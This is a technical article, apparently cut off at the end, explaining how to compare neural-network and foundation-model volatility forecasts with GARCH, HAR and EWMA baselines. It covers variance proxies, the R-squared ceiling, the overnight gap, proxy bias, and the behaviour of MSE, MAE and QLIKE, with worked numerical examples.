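# Comparing learned forecasting models with simple statistical baselines: error metrics, benchmark choice and out-of-sample testing

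## The models and the numbers being compared

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a share's daily closing price. Forecasting it means estimating its next values from past ones. Statisticians have long done this with short formulas that have a handful of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Researchers now also train neural networks with thousands to hundreds of millions of parameters, and many of their papers include a table in which the network has a lower error than a simple formula. The simple formula is the baseline, the forecast a new model has to beat. In finance it is most often GARCH, a three-parameter model of how strongly prices fluctuate. The tables usually report mean squared error (MSE), mean absolute error (MAE) and R-squared.

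### Returns, variance and volatility

The return on a share is its relative change in price over a period. Volatility studies mostly use the log return, rₜ = ln(Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁), where Pₜ is the closing price on day t. For small moves it nearly equals the percentage change. For example, a fall from 100 to 98 is a log return of −2.02 per cent. The variance of returns is their average squared distance from their mean, and volatility is its square root, which is in per cent like the returns.

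Engle (2004), in *Risk and Volatility*, reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a mean daily return of 0.03 per cent and a daily volatility of 0.94 per cent from 1963 to 2003. A typical day's movement was therefore about thirty times the mean return. The sign of tomorrow's return is very hard to forecast from past prices, because if many traders could tell that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today and raise its price today. The size of tomorrow's move can remain predictable, because knowing the size without the sign gives traders no reason to buy or sell the share in advance.

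An autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. For S&P 500 returns since 1990, Engle found almost no autocorrelations distinguishable from zero, while those of the squared returns were all positive and significant. Large moves tend to cluster together, as do quiet days, a pattern known as volatility clustering. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, looked for the same pattern in trades of the thirty Dow Jones shares between October 2018 and March 2019, when computers did much of the trading. Returns again had no lasting autocorrelation, but their size did. The period covers only 103 trading days, but the result matches decades of earlier work.

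Engle's explanation is that prices move when news arrives, and news comes in bursts, such as during wars, recessions and central bank meetings. Even a single announcement can make a price fluctuate for days while traders watch one another to work out what the news is worth.

### GARCH(1,1) and its relatives

Engle's ARCH model of 1982 made tomorrow's variance a weighted average of past squared shocks, with weights estimated from the data. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added past variances to the equation. The simplest version, GARCH(1,1), is

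σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + α εₜ² + β σ²ₜ

Here σ²ₜ is the conditional variance for day t, the variance of that day's return given what was known the day before. The shock εₜ is the day's return minus its expected value. For daily data the expected value is so close to zero that the return itself can be used as the shock.

Take ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90, with returns in per cent. Suppose the variance for today was 1 and the market fell by 2 per cent. The squared shock is 4, and the variance for tomorrow is

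0.02 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.02 + 0.32 + 0.90 = 1.24

The volatility forecast rises from 1 per cent to √1.24, or about 1.11 per cent. A gain of 2 per cent would have had the same effect, since squaring removes the sign. Several variants of GARCH treat gains and losses differently, because falls in share prices tend to raise volatility more than gains do.

When α + β is below 1, the variance has a long-run level of ω / (1 − α − β), which is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1 in the example. Forecasts for more distant days move back towards this level. Tomorrow's forecast exceeds it by 0.24, and this excess shrinks by 2 per cent a day, so the forecast for the day after tomorrow is 1.235 and the excess halves in about 34 days. The equation is a weighted average of three variance forecasts: the long-run level with weight 0.02, yesterday's forecast with weight 0.90 and today's squared shock with weight 0.08. Engle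 (2001), in *GARCH 101*, used the same weights for a trader whose long-run volatility is 1 per cent, whose last forecast was 2 per cent and who has just seen a 3 per cent move. The new forecast is 2.08 per cent, compared with 2.16 per cent under equal weights.

Nobody observes the conditional variance, even afterwards, so the parameters have to be estimated from the returns alone. The usual method, maximum likelihood, starts with trial values for ω, α and β and a starting variance, and runs the equation through the historical returns to get a variance for each day. It then calculates how probable the actual returns would have been if each had come from a normal distribution with that day's variance, and adjusts the parameters until this probability is as high as possible. Engle fitted the model to a portfolio of shares and bonds over the ten years to March 2000 and obtained α = 0.077 and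 β = 0.905. The squared returns had an autocorrelation of 0.210 at a lag of one day. After he divided each return by its fitted volatility, the autocorrelation of the squares fell to 0.005, so the three-parameter model had accounted for nearly all the clustering.

Bollerslev (2023), in *The story of GARCH*, looked back on dozens of extensions of the GARCH model and judged the original version "surprisingly difficult to convincingly beat" on new data. Bollerslev invented the model, but he also cites formal tests by others that support this judgement.

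Setting ω to zero and making the two remaining weights sum to one gives the exponentially weighted moving average:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = λ σ²ₜ + (1 − λ) εₜ²

The Python library arch sets λ to 0.94 by default, the value associated with the RiskMetrics system of risk measurement. In the example above, this gives a forecast of 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 4 = 1.18. Because λ is fixed in advance, no parameters need to be estimated. The model also has no long-run level, so its forecast for next month is the same as its forecast for tomorrow.

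The persistence forecast is simpler still. It sets tomorrow's value equal to today's. It works poorly for squared returns, giving 4 after the fall of 2 per cent where GARCH gives 1.24, but it can be very good for a series that moves slowly. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that if each value is the previous one plus pure noise, no method can do better in the long run, and any lower error is due to luck.

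### HAR: a regression on realized variance

GARCH uses one return a day. Where prices are available throughout the day, researchers can add up the squared returns over short intervals, typically five minutes, to get the realized variance, a much less noisy measure of that day's variance than a single squared return. Realized variance is also visibly persistent. For forty American shares, Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, reports an average autocorrelation of 0.60 at a lag of one day and 0.10 at 22 trading days, about a month.

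The standard model for such data is the heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, which Corsi (2009), in *A Simple Approximate Long-Memory Model of Realized Volatility*, introduced. With v for realized volatility, the square root of realized variance, it is

vₜ₊₁ = b₀ + b₁ vₜ + b₂ (average of v over the last 5 days) + b₃ (average of v over the last 22 days) + error

Corsi reasons that a market mixes daily traders, people who adjust their holdings weekly and institutions that do so monthly or less often, and that each group reacts to volatility on its own timescale. Ordinary least squares is enough to estimate the four coefficients. This example uses invented coefficients of b₀ = 0.1, b₁ = 0.4, b₂ = 0.3 and b₃ = 0.2. If volatility was 1.5 per cent today and averaged 1.2 over the week and 1.0 over the month, the forecast is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.2 = 1.26 per cent. The same regression works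 on the variance.

Log-HAR is the regression in logarithms:

ln vₜ₊₁ = b₀ + b₁ ln vₜ + b₂ (weekly term) + b₃ (monthly term) + error

Taking logarithms reduces the influence of occasional very large values and ensures that the volatility forecast is never negative. But the exponential of an average logarithm is lower than the average of the original values. To correct for this when converting the forecast back to a volatility, Brini adds half the variance of the regression's errors before taking the exponential.

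### Recurrent networks and foundation models

A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one value at a time and updates a set of internal numbers, its state, at each step. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a common type with extra components that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to add. Xu, Liechty and colleagues (2024), in *GARCH-Informed Neural Networks for Volatility Prediction in Financial Markets*, built an LSTM that takes in 90 past daily variances, each a single squared deviation of a return, and outputs the next day's variance. It has three LSTM layers of 256 units each, with about 1.3 million adjustable weights in total. Training changes these weights little by little to reduce the squared error on past data. The network has no preset equation for the variance.

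A time series foundation model is a large network already trained on many series, from fields such as weather, energy and retail. A user supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast, often without any further training, which is called zero-shot use. Brini compared nine models, ranging from under one million to 205 million parameters, and gave most of them the last 1,000 daily volatilities of an asset. Current models accept more. In the configurations that *It's TIME* (2026) used for benchmarking, the limit is 8,192 past values for Amazon's Chronos-2 and 4,096 for Google's TimesFM 2.5. The output is usually a range of possible futures instead of one number. According to *Chronos-2* (2026), the model produces a set of quantiles, values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities, for many future steps in one pass. To score such a model on MSE or MAE, the researcher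 must first reduce the range to a single figure, choosing either the mean or the median.

### MSE, MAE and R-squared on five days

Write yₜ for the outcome on day t, ŷₜ for the forecast, n for the number of days and ȳ for the mean of the outcomes. Then

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)²

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ|

R² = 1 − Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)² / Σ (yₜ − ȳ)²

The table applies them to five invented daily variances with a mean of 2.

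| Day | Outcome | Forecast | Error | Squared error | Absolute error | Squared distance of outcome from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | | | 3.25 | 3.5 | 6 |

The MSE is 3.25 / 5 = 0.65, the MAE is 3.5 / 5 = 0.70 and R² is 1 − 3.25 / 6 = 0.46. The one turbulent day accounts for 69 per cent of the squared error and 43 per cent of the absolute error, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

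A forecast of 2, the mean outcome, on every day would have an MSE of 1.2, an MAE of 0.8 and an R² of exactly 0. If the outcome on the day before the table begins was 1, the persistence forecasts are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4. Their MSE is 3, their MAE is 1.4 and their R² is −1.5. A negative R² means that the forecasts had a larger squared error than the constant mean. On a given set of days, R² is the MSE on another scale, as in 1 − 0.65 / 1.2. The two metrics therefore always rank models scored on the same days in the same order, so if a paper reports a win on MSE for one dataset, a win on R² for that dataset adds no further evidence.

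### In-sample and out-of-sample

An in-sample error is measured on the same days used to fit the model, and an out-of-sample error is measured on days not used to fit it. The difference matters most for flexible models. A polynomial with five coefficients can pass exactly through the five outcomes in the table, which gives an in-sample MSE of 0 and an R² of 1. Extended to day 6, the same curve gives a variance of −29, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

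GARCH has too few parameters to go wrong in that way, but it also needs testing on new data. Engle used his fitted model to compute a daily value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1 day in 100. Over the ten years used for fitting, losses exceeded it about 1 per cent of the time, as they should by construction. He then kept the parameters fixed and updated the variance each day for the next year and a quarter, when share prices fell heavily. Losses exceeded the value at risk once, when about three times would have been normal, so the model was slightly too cautious but still worked in a different market.

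In an out-of-sample test, the forecaster can make all the forecasts from one date (a fixed origin) or repeatedly move the date forward and forecast again, using only past data each time (a rolling origin). Brini refitted each statistical model every day on the latest 1,000 trading days, so a history of 2,786 days gave 1,786 forecasts for each share.

### The parts of a comparison

Anyone who compares a network with a baseline has to make several choices besides the models, and each can affect the result. The first is the target, the number used in place of a variance that can't be observed directly. Xu and colleagues scored their forecasts against one squared daily deviation, while Brini used volatility computed from five-minute returns. The second is the loss function, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. If the paper quotes R-squared, the reader needs to know which reference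 forecast is in the denominator. Researchers also choose the baseline, how much data and care go into fitting it, and how to divide the data into periods for fitting and testing. It is harder to see in a finished paper how many datasets, settings and training runs they tried, and whether they chose among them before or after seeing the scores. The last question is whether the gap between two average errors is larger than chance would produce. Hewamalage and colleagues list a statistical test for this as an optional step in forecast evaluation.

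## The target: a variance that is never observed

Even after a day is over, a researcher knows the return but not how widely the possible returns were spread, just as one throw of a die does not show whether it is loaded. Researchers therefore score variance forecasts against a proxy, an observable stand-in for the variance. The same forecasts can have an R-squared below 0.05 against one proxy and nearly 0.5 against another.

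### The squared daily return

The simplest proxy is the day's squared return, which requires only closing prices. Write the day's shock as

εₜ = σₜ zₜ

where zₜ is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1, normally distributed in the basic GARCH model. The squared return is then σ²ₜ zₜ². Because zₜ² averages 1, the squared return equals the variance on average, which makes it an unbiased proxy.

The squared return is a very poor guide to the variance on any single day. With normal draws, it is less than half the variance on 52 per cent of days and more than double the variance on 16 per cent. On 8 per cent of days it is below a hundredth of the variance, because the price closed almost where it had closed the day before, however much it moved in between. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2004) gives the expected squared error of this proxy as 2σ⁴,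 so its root mean squared error is about 1.4 times the variance.

### The ceiling on R-squared

Suppose the GARCH(1,1) equation describes a market exactly and the forecaster knows its parameters. No other forecast from past returns can have a lower expected squared error than the GARCH forecast, yet its R-squared against squared returns is still low.

Let uₜ = εₜ² − σ²ₜ, the part of the squared return that nobody could foresee. It averages zero and is uncorrelated with σ²ₜ. Putting εₜ² = σ²ₜ + uₜ into the GARCH equation gives

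σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + (α + β) σ²ₜ + α uₜ

Write Var for the variance of a quantity over a long run of days. The constant ω drops out, and since σ²ₜ₊₁ and σ²ₜ vary equally in the long run,

Var(σ²) = (α + β)² Var(σ²) + α² Var(u)

Var(σ²) = α² Var(u) / (1 − (α + β)²)

The squared return is the sum of the two uncorrelated parts, so Var(ε²) = Var(σ²) + Var(u). The perfect forecast leaves only u as its error. Its R-squared is therefore

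R² = Var(σ²) / (Var(σ²) + Var(u)) = α² / (1 − β² − 2αβ)

With α = 0.08 and β = 0.90 this is 0.0064 / (1 − 0.81 − 0.144) = 0.0064 / 0.046, or about 0.14. Engle's estimates for the portfolio of shares and bonds, 0.077 and 0.905, also give 0.14. In the example with a long-run variance of 1, the perfect forecast has an MSE of 2.96 and a constant forecast of 1 has an MSE of 3.43, so knowing the true variance every day lowers the error by only 14 per cent.

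There is also a limit that does not depend on the GARCH equation. Let κ be the average of z⁴, known as the kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for distributions with heavy tails. Let M be the average of σ⁴ and m the average of σ². Then Var(σ²) = M − m² and Var(ε²) = κM − m², so

R² = (M − m²) / (κM − m²) < 1/κ

The inequality holds because subtracting m² from both the numerator and denominator of M / (κM) shrinks the numerator proportionally more. With normal shocks, κ is 3, so R² stays below one third. With shocks from a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, a common choice for returns, κ is 6 and the limit is one sixth.

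This limit applies to a neural network as much as to GARCH, because the limit depends only on a return being a volatility times a random draw. An R-squared of 0.8 over a long test on daily data is a sign that the target was not the raw squared return. For example, some researchers smooth the target before scoring, a practice covered in a later section.

### The charge that GARCH forecasts are useless

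In the 1980s and 1990s many researchers regressed squared returns on GARCH forecasts and found very low R-squared values. Published values were 0.039 for weekly returns on the S&P 100 share index, 0.024 for daily returns on the German mark against the dollar, and between 0.001 and 0.045 for weekly returns on five currencies. Some researchers concluded that the models had little practical use, although the models' parameters were highly significant in the data used for fitting.

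Andersen and Bollerslev (1998) replied in *Answering the Skeptics* that a correct model should produce values like these. They fitted GARCH(1,1) to five years of daily returns on the mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar, up to September 1992, and forecast each of the next 260 weekdays. The R-squared was 0.047 for the mark and 0.026 for the yen. With their estimated parameters, the formula above gives 0.064 and 0.096 for a perfect model. The actual values were lower, but so sensitive to noise that measuring the day from midnight to midnight Greenwich time, instead of noon to noon, cut them to 0.021 and 0.012.

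They then kept the forecasts but replaced the target, the squared daily return, with realized variance computed from eight-hour, one-hour and five-minute returns. They also simulated a million days of a market with similar parameters, in which the variance changed continuously and they knew its true value.

| Returns per day in the target | R-squared, mark | R-squared, yen | R-squared, simulated mark |
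|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| 3 (eight hours each) | 0.133 | 0.095 | 0.151 |
| 24 (one hour each) | 0.331 | 0.237 | 0.383 |
| 288 (five minutes each) | 0.479 | 0.392 | 0.483 |
| True variance | unknown | unknown | 0.495 |

The R-squared for the Deutsche mark rose tenfold with no change to the model. In the simulation, the mean squared error of the GARCH forecast was 1.221 against squared returns and 0.084 against the true variance, so over nine tenths of the apparent error came from the target. The R-squared is near one half rather than 1 mainly because the GARCH forecast uses only one return a day, which gives only a rough estimate of the current variance. Random movement in the variance during the day being forecast accounts for only a small part of the gap.

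The real data cover one year and two currencies, and dropping the two most volatile days raises the R-squared for the yen from 0.392 to 0.456. The R-squared also comes from a regression, so it does not penalise a forecast for being too high or too low by a constant factor. But Hansen and Lunde (2001), in *A Comparison of Volatility Models*, found the same contrast with a much larger set of models. They forecast the same year of mark returns with 330 variants of ARCH and GARCH, and the R-squared was typically 2 to 4 per cent against squared returns and 35 to 45 per cent against five-minute data.

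### Realized variance

Patton shows that if the variance is constant during the day and returns are normal, the expected squared error is 2σ⁴ for the squared daily return and 2σ⁴/m for realized variance computed from m returns. A New York trading day of six and a half hours has 78 five-minute returns, so using them reduces the root mean squared error from 141 per cent of the variance to 16 per cent.

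Noise in the proxy makes a real improvement look smaller in percentage terms, because it adds the same amount to both models' errors on average. In the GARCH example, suppose a baseline has a mean squared distance of 0.24 from the true variance and a network halves it to 0.12. Against squared returns the MSEs are 3.19 and 3.07, and the network appears 4 per cent better. Against 78 five-minute returns they are 0.28 and 0.16, an improvement of 43 per cent. So a small percentage gain on squared returns may reflect a large difference in quality, or it may be luck.

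Noise in the proxy also makes it more likely that the worse forecaster wins by chance. Suppose a calm market has a true variance of 1 every day, and one forecaster always predicts 1.0 while another always predicts 1.2. If the proxy is p, the first forecaster's squared error is lower by 0.44 − 0.4p, which averages 0.04. But on a day when the market moves by 2 per cent, the squared return is 4 and the second forecaster's squared error is lower by 1.16, as much as the first's average advantage adds up to over 29 days. The average gap reaches twice its standard error after about 800 days if the proxy is the daily squared return, and after about 10 days if the proxy uses 78 returns a day. Holzmann and Klar (2023) proved in general that more precise proxies make tests comparing forecasts more likely to detect a real difference. Where only daily returns exist, *Volatility prediction comparison via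 robust volatility proxies* (2021) proposes limiting the influence of extreme returns on the proxy, which makes comparisons steadier in small samples.

Dividing the day into ever shorter intervals would remove the noise if prices moved smoothly, but recorded prices contain small errors. Trades take place at the dealer's buying price or the slightly higher selling price, so the recorded price jumps between the two even when the share's value has not changed. Suppose each recorded price is, at random, 0.02 per cent above or below the true one. The errors then add 0.0008, in squared per cent, to the variance of each return. If the true daily variance is 1, they add 0.06 to realized variance from five-minute returns, 0.31 from one-minute returns and 18.7 from one-second returns.

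Five minutes is the usual compromise between the two problems, and Brini cites earlier work that found it hard to beat. It is less suitable for infrequently traded shares, since many of their five-minute returns are calculated from stale prices. Hansen and Lunde, in *Realized Variance and MMS Noise*, found that the errors in real data, unlike those in the example, are correlated over time and with movements in the true price, so a correction that assumes independent errors can go wrong.

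Researchers must also choose whether to forecast the variance or its square root, the volatility, because a good forecast of one is not a good forecast of the other. If volatility is equally likely to be 1 or 2 per cent, its mean is 1.5, which squares to 2.25, but the mean variance is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. Brini's models forecast volatility, and realized variance exceeded their squared forecasts by 3 to 72 per cent on average, depending on the model and the horizon.

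### The daily range

Many older or less traded assets have no five-minute prices, but newspapers and databases have long recorded each day's highest and lowest price. When the price ends the day where it began, the squared return is zero, but the range still reflects the movement in between. If the log price follows a random walk in continuous time with constant volatility, the squared log range averages 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, times the variance, so dividing it by 2.77 gives an unbiased proxy. For example, a high of 102 and a low of 100 make a log range of 1.98 per cent, and 1.98² / 2.77 is a variance of 1.41.

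Patton calculates that the range-based estimate of daily variance has an expected squared error of 0.41σ⁴, about a fifth of that of the squared daily return and about the same as that of the sum of five squared intraday returns. The estimate did better in Andersen and Bollerslev's simulations, where it was about as accurate as using returns over two or three hours. However, the factor 2.77 depends on the assumption that prices follow a random walk, and it is wrong when prices jump or volatility changes during the day.

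### The overnight gap

Currencies trade around the clock on weekdays, but share exchanges close overnight. The usual daily return runs from one close to the next and includes the overnight move, so a GARCH model fitted to it forecasts the variance of the full 24 hours. Realized variance usually covers only the hours from open to close. Pollok (2022) warns in *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* that this leaves out a part of the day in which prices often move substantially. Using index futures, which trade almost 24 hours a day, Zhang and Zhao (2021) found in *Is Overnight Volatility Overlooked?* that more than 40 per cent of the daily volatility of the S&P 500 and NASDAQ 100 arises overnight.

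The mismatch can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Suppose that 40 per cent of each day's variance arises overnight, and return to the GARCH example with a long-run variance of 1. The target is then 0.6σ²ₜ. A forecaster who knows σ²ₜ exactly is too high by 0.4σ²ₜ every day. Ignoring noise in the target, this perfect GARCH forecast has an MSE of 0.24, while a constant forecast of 0.6, which uses no information about recent market movements, has a lower MSE of 0.17. A network trained on open-to-close realized variance would have the same unfair advantage, because it would learn the level of 0.6 from its training data, whereas GARCH is not fitted to data at that level.

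Hansen and Lunde met this problem with shares in IBM from June 1999 to May 2000. They multiplied realized variance by

c = (sum of squared close-to-close returns) / (sum of open-to-close realized variances)

so that the scaled target has the same average as the squared returns. For IBM, c was 4.49. The exchange was open for 6.5 of 24 hours, so scaling by time alone would have given 3.7. Possible reasons for the difference include more variance per hour overnight, and the curves that they drew through the price quotes, which may have smoothed away some of the movement during the day. The factor matters for MSE and similar measures. A regression R-squared would not reveal the problem, because it gives a perfect 1 to a model that always forecasts exactly half of the outcome.

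Hansen and Lunde calculated c from the test year and argued that this favours no model. That is reasonable when every model forecasts close-to-close variance, as theirs did. If a network has been trained on open-to-close data, it is safer to calculate c on the fitting period and divide the GARCH forecast by it, which puts both forecasts on the same scale without altering the target.

Another remedy is to add the squared overnight return to realized variance. The total is an unbiased proxy for the whole day's variance, but the overnight part is noisy because it is a single squared return. If 40 per cent of the variance occurs overnight, the expected squared error of the total is 0.33σ⁴, about 36 times that of the daytime part alone but a sixth of that of the squared daily return. *A Realized Variance for the Whole Day Based on Intermittent High-Frequency Data* (Hansen and Lunde, 2005) derives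 the weights on the two parts that make the total as accurate as possible. A researcher can also avoid the mismatch by fitting GARCH to open-to-close returns.

### Biased proxies

Noise in the proxy averages out over a long test, but bias does not. Patton proved that if the proxy is noisy but unbiased, some loss functions, including squared error, rank forecasts correctly on average, while absolute error can fail to. Nagata and Oya (2012), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, point out that trading frictions make realized variance biased in practice, and that this bias can put competing models in the wrong order. They propose a comparison method that accounts for the bias, which worked well in their simulations.

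The example of recorded prices shows how little bias this takes. The true variance was 1 and five-minute realized variance averaged 1.06. A forecast of 1.0 is exactly right and a forecast of 1.1 is 10 per cent too high, but 1.1 is closer to 1.06 and has the lower MSE, however long the test runs. As with the overnight gap, a model trained on realized variance learns the bias, but a GARCH model fitted to daily returns does not. A simple check is to compare the average realized variance with the average squared return over the same hours. In Hansen and Lunde's mark data, which have no overnight gap on weekdays, five-minute realized variance was 19 per cent higher than the squared return on average. Frictions may explain part of this, but an average of only 260 squared returns can easily be off by 10 per cent by chance.

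Realized variance is a noisy estimate even when it is unbiased. *Correcting the Errors* adjusts forecast scores for this noise and so estimates volatility to be markedly more predictable. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Online Forecast Evaluation with High-Frequency Proxies*, observe that most forecasting studies still treat the error as negligible. Their method builds a confidence set for the true value from each period's proxy and accepts any forecast inside it. For one day of 78 five-minute returns, assumed normal with constant variance, a 95 per cent interval extends about 31 per cent either side of realized variance, so the data cannot separate forecasts that differ by 10 per cent.

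### Smooth forecasts and jagged targets

Papers often plot forecasts over outcomes, and a GARCH forecast looks poor when plotted over squared returns. In Andersen and Bollerslev's plot for the mark, the forecast is a nearly flat line beneath a row of spikes. The same forecast follows five-minute realized variance closely except in a few episodes.

A good forecast varies less than its target, because the outcome is the forecast plus an unforeseeable part. In the GARCH example, the perfect forecast has a standard deviation of 0.69, while the squared return has one of 1.85. A forecast that varied as much as the squared return would be much worse. The persistence forecast, which repeats the previous day's squared return, has an MSE of 5.46, compared with 3.43 for the constant forecast and 2.96 for the perfect forecast.

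A smooth forecast isn't necessarily a good one either, since a constant forecast is the smoothest of all. A flat line may come from a model that forecasts the variance accurately but is plotted against a noisy target, or from a network that has learned only the average. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the plot, but they can by using a less noisy proxy for the variance. With such a proxy, the R-squared of the GARCH forecasts in Andersen and Bollerslev's data rose from 0.047 to 0.479, while that of a constant forecast would have stayed at zero.

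## Squared error, absolute error and QLIKE

For a given target, the loss function determines which forecast is best. The mean of the possible outcomes minimizes expected squared error, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. For squared returns, the median is less than half the mean, so a model can beat others on mean absolute error by forecasting a variance far below the true one.

### The mean and the median

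If a variable has five equally likely outcomes of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1.1 and 3, its mean is 1 and its median is 0.5. Forecasting the mean gives an MSE of 1.11 and an MAE of 0.84. Forecasting the median gives an MSE of 1.36 and an MAE of 0.74, so the mean is the better forecast under MSE and the median is better under MAE.

For squared error, the reason is an identity that holds for any forecast x:

average of (y − x)² = variance of y + (mean of y − x)²

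The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when x is the mean. In the example, a forecast of 0.5 makes this term 0.25, which is the difference between the two MSEs.

Raising a forecast by a small amount increases the absolute error by that amount for every outcome below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above it. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the MAE as long as more than half of the outcomes lie above it, so the best forecast is the median. If the largest outcome were 300 instead of 3, the best forecast under MAE would still be 0.5, because the median would not change.

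Gneiting (2009) generalized this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. A loss function is consistent for a feature of the distribution, such as its mean, if forecasting that feature always minimizes the expected loss. Gneiting recommends that whoever asks for forecasts either announce the loss function in advance or name the feature and score the forecasts with a loss consistent for it. Researchers often do neither. In the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Gneiting counted 32 papers that compared forecasts by an average error. Of these, 21 used squared errors, 10 absolute errors and 8 percentage errors. Some papers applied several measures to the same forecasts.

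### Absolute error on squared returns

Suppose the true variance is 1 every day, returns are normal and the target is the squared return. The squared return averages 1, but half of the time it is below 0.455. The expected scores are:

| Forecast | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true variance) | 2.00 | 0.968 |
| 0.455 (the median squared return) | 2.30 | 0.857 |
| 0.041 | 2.92 | 0.968 |

The true variance has the lowest expected MSE, but its expected MAE is higher than that of any forecast between 0.041 and 1 times the true variance. A forecaster could therefore report a twentieth of the true variance and still score better on MAE than by reporting the true variance itself. A longer test does not help, because the average scores converge to these expected values. Heavy tails make the problem worse. If returns follow a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the median squared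 return is only 0.34 of the variance.

Gneiting showed the same effect in a simulated market that followed a GARCH(1,1) equation with a long-run variance of 1. One forecaster knew the true variance for each of 100,000 days and forecast it. Another, the pessimist, forecast 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a clearly lower MSE (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower MAE (0.96 against 0.97). Forecasting 0.455 times the true variance each day would have given an MAE of 0.86.

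A network trained to minimise absolute error on squared returns learns to forecast their median, while GARCH forecasts their mean. The network's MAE will therefore be 11 per cent lower even if its forecasts contain the same information about the variance as GARCH's. A researcher can test for this by multiplying the GARCH forecasts by a constant, estimated on the fitting period to minimise absolute error. Any advantage that disappears after this step did not come from better volatility forecasts.

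### Which losses give the right ranking on a noisy proxy

Patton calls a loss function robust if it ranks forecasts by expected loss in the same order whether they are scored against the true variance or any unbiased proxy for it.

To see why squared error passes, write p for the proxy and h₁ and h₂ for two forecasts. The difference between their losses on one day is

(p − h₁)² − (p − h₂)² = h₁² − h₂² − 2(h₁ − h₂)p

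The p² terms cancel, leaving an expression that is linear in p. The forecaster fixed h₁ and h₂ before the day began, so the average of this expression depends only on the average of p, which is the true variance.

Absolute error does not have this property. When the true variance is 1, a forecast of 1 has an absolute error 0.545 lower than a forecast of 0.455 every day, if both are measured against the true variance. Measured against squared returns, the forecast of 1 is better by 0.545 only on the 32 per cent of days when the squared return exceeds 1, and worse by 0.545 on the 50 per cent of days when the squared return is below 0.455. The few very large squared returns favour the forecast of 1 by no more than a squared return of 1 does, although they raise the average to 1.

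Squared error on volatility fails for a different reason. Expanding it gives

(√p − √h)² = p − 2√p √h + h

which contains √p, and the average of a square root is lower than the square root of the average. With normal returns and a true volatility of 1, the absolute return averages 0.80. That is the best volatility forecast under this loss, and it corresponds to a variance of 0.64.

Patton proved that, under some technical conditions such as smoothness, a loss is robust exactly when it has the form

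L(p, h) = A(h) + B(p) + C(h)(p − h)

where C is a decreasing function and A is the function whose slope is C. Setting C(h) = −2h gives squared error. Setting C(h) = 1/h gives a loss known as QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood. Infinitely many other losses have this form, but squared error is the only one that depends on the error p − h alone, and QLIKE the only one that depends on the ratio p/h alone. Both also give the same ranking whatever the units, which is not true of every robust loss. Patton constructed one under which 1/3 is a better forecast than 3/2 for a variance of 1, but a worse one after every number is doubled.

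Patton also calculated the best forecast under various losses as a multiple of the true variance. A value of 1 means that the best forecast is the true variance.

| Loss | Squared return, normal | Squared return, Student's t (6 d.f.) | 78 five-minute returns, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| QLIKE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute error on variance | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
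| Squared error on volatility | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on log variance | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Squared error divided by squared forecast | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.03 |

The last column assumes a constant variance during the day, and the choice of loss hardly matters there. Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, checked whether the same is true in more realistic simulations. It was in two models where the variance drifted gently. In a third, where volatility could change abruptly, the best forecast under absolute error was only 0.35 of the true value, even with five-minute returns. The variance over such a day is hard to predict and has a long upper tail, so its median is far below its mean, however precisely a researcher measures it afterwards.

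MAE remains common in volatility papers. *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH* (2026) reports it on the variance scale alongside MSE and QLIKE, and *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026) uses MSE and MAE on the volatility scale as its main scores, with QLIKE as a secondary one. Such scores may do little harm when the variance proxy is precise, but when the proxy is the squared daily return, MAE is almost useless for judging which model forecast the variance better.

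Robust losses also require an unbiased proxy. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) uses QLIKE as its main score, and its target is a smoothed estimate from daily opening, high, low and closing prices. The paper warns that Patton's result does not prove this target to be an unbiased proxy for the next day's variance.

### QLIKE

For an outcome y and a forecast h, both variances, QLIKE is

QLIKE = y/h − ln(y/h) − 1

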